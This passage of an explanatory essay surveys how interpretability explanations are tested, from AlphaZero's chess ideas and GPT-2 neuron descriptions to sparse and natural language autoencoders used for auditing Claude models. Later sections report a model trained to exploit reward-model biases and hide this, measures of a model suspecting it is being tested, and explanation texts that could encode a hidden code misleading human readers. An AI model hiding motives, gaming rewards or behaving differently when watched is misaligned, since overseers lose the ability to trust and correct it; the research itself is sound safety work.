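Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the ideas. After studying AlphaZero's analysis of those positions, they tried new ones. They solved 13 of 52 positions (25%) before studying the analysis and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, though one improved only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved for 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

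The study counted a grandmaster's answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it tested simulatability, or how well the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero. They became better at predicting its moves, but the study did not show that they played better chess. The evidence that AlphaZero's moves are good comes mainly from its playing strength.

The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for surprising moves. The researchers acknowledge this, though they think players at this level are less prone to it. They had checked for something similar in the early version of AlphaZero, which learned an idea faster from positions that illustrated it than from random ones. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions would have provided the same check for people, but it would have been hard to recruit because there are so few grandmasters this strong.

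*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer account of the study, also reports that strengthening a direction in AlphaZero's activations could make it better at puzzles on the matching theme. This is evidence that the network uses such directions, but the experiment tested themes that people had already named, not the new ideas.

The chess positions also show how people can come to accept a model's answer for good reasons. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. After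 seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". Other players can check this reasoning on a board without trusting AlphaZero.

### When to side with the model

The best reason to side with a model is evidence that neither the model nor the annotators influenced, such as a machine-checked proof, a tissue sample or patients' later outcomes. When no such evidence exists for an item, researchers can check the model's record on similar items by having experts settle a random sample of past disagreements. The experts shouldn't know which answer came from the model, since people tend to adopt a model's suggestions. If the model was right in 34 of 50 cases, its true rate is probably between 54% and 79%, which is high enough to take its disagreements with annotators seriously but too low to accept its answer every time.

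In the yes-or-no example, replacing the label with the model's answer wherever the two disagree would raise the accuracy of the labels from 90% to 95%. But every label would then match the model's answer, so the model would score 100% and the labels would be useless for testing it, though other models could still learn from them.

A model may predict people's reactions better than a few annotators can, but its predictions are correct only if they match those reactions. If it predicts that most players would not find "You are sick at this game" offensive, and a survey shows that most of them do, the model is wrong.

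Only some of the record is useful for judging reports like the one about the diamond. Suppose a reporter says the diamond is gone, and someone opens the vault and finds the pedestal empty. This is evidence for the reporter only if the footage still showed a diamond, because a human simulator would have given the same report if the footage had shown an empty pedestal. To tell which kind of reporter they have, developers therefore need cases in which the footage misled people and someone later discovered what had happened.

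## Whether different tests pick the same explanations

Researchers can test an explanation of a model by checking whether it matches human labels, helps someone predict what the model will do, or correctly identifies a cause inside the model. If the same explanations did best on all three tests, researchers could use whichever test was easiest to run. Otherwise, they have to justify the test they choose.

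Some evidence already suggests that different tests rank explanations differently. Klotz and colleagues tested features on everyday scenes and found that how well the features matched human labels was almost unrelated to how they responded to edited pictures. Studies of language models have since run more kinds of test on the same explanations.

### Neuron descriptions under observation and intervention

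In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score each description, they had GPT-4 use it to simulate the neuron's activity, then compared the result with the real activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) retested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

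They first observed how the neurons responded to new sentences. The neurons activated on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions (precision), and 50% of the words and phrases that activated them fitted the descriptions (recall). The average F1 was 0.56. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, activated on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday".

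F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so descriptions that scored better in simulation were no more accurate. The correlation is less striking given that all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1 and so differed little. The low F1 is stronger evidence that simulation had missed many errors.

Simulation used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random excerpts will rarely contain "2001", so the description can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. Huang and colleagues caught such errors by deliberately testing words like "2001".

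They then used interchange interventions to test whether the neurons affected the model's answers. For example, if some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activity with their activity from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their high-scoring descriptions changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen neurons. Only neurons chosen for descriptions about numbers changed them more often.

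Neurons chosen for being active on the relevant words and inactive on the task's other words had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. Observing neurons on the task's own inputs therefore predicted the effects of intervening on them fairly well, while the simulation scores predicted those effects poorly.

### Random features and random networks

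Tests can also agree because they all miss the same problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. If the usual tests measure how well an autoencoder has learned a model's features, the ordinary ones should score much higher.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near a random start |
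|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a labelled concept, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test is an intervention, such as copying feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French. Even this test did not distinguish the two versions.

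However, the autoencoders whose directions were kept "near a random start" still had room to learn. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to its start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. These two tests can therefore detect a complete lack of learned directions, but are poor at telling partly learned directions from fully learned ones.

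The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding most of the true features. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

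Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model's weights instead of the autoencoder's. They then trained autoencoders on the randomised models and had another model write descriptions of the features. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, these descriptions predicted which tokens activated a feature about as well as descriptions of features from the trained version. The gap was wider for small models.

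The descriptions of the random networks may well have been correct. Many of the features responded to only one or a few tokens, so a description like "the word 'sick'" could be accurate even though the network had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues could tell the trained network from the random ones by measuring how varied each feature's tokens were. Features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers of the trained network, but not of the random ones.

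Sometimes two tests favour opposite choices. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied how many features an autoencoder for GPT-2 could use at once. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 cut the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89 in their widest autoencoders. But it also lowered the chance that a rare feature stayed active when the text was paraphrased, from 0.645 to 0.497 averaged over three widths. A researcher choosing by reconstruction error would therefore pick 128 rather than the 32 favoured by the paraphrase test. However, some rare features may track particular wording, and those should turn off when the text is paraphrased.

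Even a single test can lead to two conclusions, depending on how researchers average the results. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found autoencoders that looked interpretable in a plain average over thousands of features, although the features that contributed most to the activations were harder to interpret than the rest.

### Explanations that another model can decode

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary sentences, which people can read and check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic, mainly for auditing its Claude models. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild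 the activation. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and report:

share of variance explained = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. The share is 0 if the autoencoder always guesses the average and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, the share is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

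The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To get readable English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries containing Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The method needs no human labels, but its vocabulary comes from another model's guesses.

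Some claims in the explanations are about the input, so researchers can check them by reading it, and many are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were more often right than claims about details. The share of false claims stayed about the same during training, although reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for judging individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases in which reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

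The researchers also tested explanations by steering the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor produce activations from the original and edited explanations, then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house", though some were garbled.

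The same explanation failed a check of its claims about the input because it contained an invented quotation about wearing a white jacket, but its main theme partly passed a causal test. A single score for the whole text would hide this difference.

In another test, the researchers knew the answer in advance. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers in an earlier study had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors with the tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model.

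This is good evidence that the explanations can reveal something hidden, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. Success also depended on the layer, since explanations from a later one mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. In a simpler test with planted secrets, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described how the activations of altered models differed from those of the originals. These descriptions revealed the hidden word for most of the altered models.

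### Suspicion of being tested

Developers also want to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. They have no direct reference label for this, because nobody can observe the suspicion and the model may not mention it. If developers ask afterwards, the model may work out the answer only then, or answer dishonestly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an indirect check. They read explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of them. They then made three comparisons in which suspicion should rise or fall:

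- They compared tests with real use.
- They strengthened or weakened a direction in the activations that they had found by telling the model it was being tested.
- They rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary requests.

The share of flagged transcripts changed as expected, though some effects of the rewriting were too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic reports signs of suspicion on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, and in less than 1% of real conversations on its website.

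Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%. Their labels are a good reference for the content of the explanations, but not for whether the model suspected anything. The researchers warn that the percentages are not calibrated, because the threshold of one flagged token out of 50 is arbitrary. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly mentioned its suspicion more often than it appeared in the explanations, so the measure missed some cases.

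Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an activation that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass the same checks. They think the comparisons show that something in the model differs between tests and real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

This objection is strong for the comparisons that change the prompt. Formatting is a weaker explanation for the steering results, because the prompt stayed the same. But the steering direction might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief. The measure flagged 2 of 50 internal coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations, so the topic alone may trigger it.

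### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue more broadly that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a verbalizer describes the moderation model's activation as "an insulting message to a player, flagged because of the word 'sick'". The words "insulting message to a player" may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. The rest is false, because "You are" caused the flag. Correcting the explanation would improve the score only if the new words moved the rebuilt activation closer to the original. Deleting "sick" from the comment would expose the mistake.

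Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat reconstruction as proof and backed up their case studies with other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend trusting recurring themes over single claims, and warn that the verbalizer may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. But Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are hardest to find where the tool would be most useful, such as in detecting a hidden motive that researchers didn't plant.

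They propose three conditions for using such texts as evidence. Researchers should test a sample of the claims about what an activation does by intervening on the model. They should report those claims separately from words that only identify the activation. They should also check more strictly when a mistake would be more serious, and always publish the error rate for the claims they can check. These rules are sensible, but an intervention may not settle what a state should be called. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited "rewarded" to "penalised" in an explanation, the model's answers changed. Šekrst and Geld note that the activation might represent a belief or the instructions for the task.

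In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no reconstruction score can show how well a reader will understand the text. For example, if the verbalizer always wrote "punished" instead of "rewarded" and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the score would be unchanged, but the text would mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French, which reduced the variance explained only slightly. This is evidence against a code based on exact wording, but paraphrasing could leave a consistent swap of meanings intact.

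Denamganaï also tested what readers could learn from the explanations of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model acted as the reader and had to rank a true account of a conversation above false ones that changed one or two claims. Its score was the share it achieved of the possible improvement over a reader given shuffled evidence. The reader scored 92% to 100% with the transcript, but 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the explanation. When the task was only to pick out the right conversation, scores for Qwen were 58% to 74%. The explanations therefore helped the reader much more with identifying a conversation than with getting its details right.

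An experiment that Denamganaï cites gives even less support for using reconstruction as a standard. Researchers started training an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The autoencoder ended up explaining 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained in the usual way, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the usual one. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of the information it needed. The experiment used one small model, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

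### A partial reply from the developers

Bazzani and Mossing, who also worked on the original paper, accept part of this criticism in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tracked several test scores during training. All the scores rose over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving and the explanations got better at revealing a secret word, but they got worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. The best point to stop training therefore depends on what an auditor wants to find.

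The researchers also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague, but doing it briefly at the end made them substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the explanations less often revealed concepts they had injected into the activations. The reward helps with claims that a judge can check against the text, but it doesn't cover claims about the model's reasoning.

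None of the changes made it easier to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The reference label comes from rerunning the model without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done. They cite the August study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which natural language autoencoders did not help predict the effects of edited prompts.

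Denamganaï's results suggest another account. In both models studied, a simple probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. The two studies used different models and hints, so both accounts may be right. Still, an explanation's failure to mention a cause is only weak evidence that the cause is absent.

### Which tests to combine

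Each test misses certain failures, so the right combination depends on which failures matter.

| Possible failure | Tests that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The description fits only the strongest examples | Try new inputs that fit the description, and collect other inputs that activate the feature |
| The method would score well even if nothing had been learned | Repeat the test with random features and on a random network |
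| The text has the right topic but the wrong details | Check its claims against the input, and see whether a reader can tell the true account from close false ones |
| The text uses words in a private sense | Paraphrase it, and have an outside reader use it to answer questions with known answers |
| The activation contains the information but the model doesn't use it | Change the activation as the text implies, and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size |
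| The verbalizer is guessing from the topic | Plant a secret that the topic doesn't give away, and compare with an auditor who has only the transcripts |

To check measures of a model's suspicion that it is being tested, researchers could add two kinds of transcript to the existing comparisons. The first is real conversations about AI testing that give the model no reason to suspect a test, and the second is tests that contain a subtle clue but don't mention testing. A measure of suspicion should stay low on the first kind and rise on the second. Researchers could also train a model to treat a harmless marker as a sign of a test, which would give them something close to a reference label. They would still have to assume that suspicion trained this way looks the same inside the model as suspicion that arises on its own.
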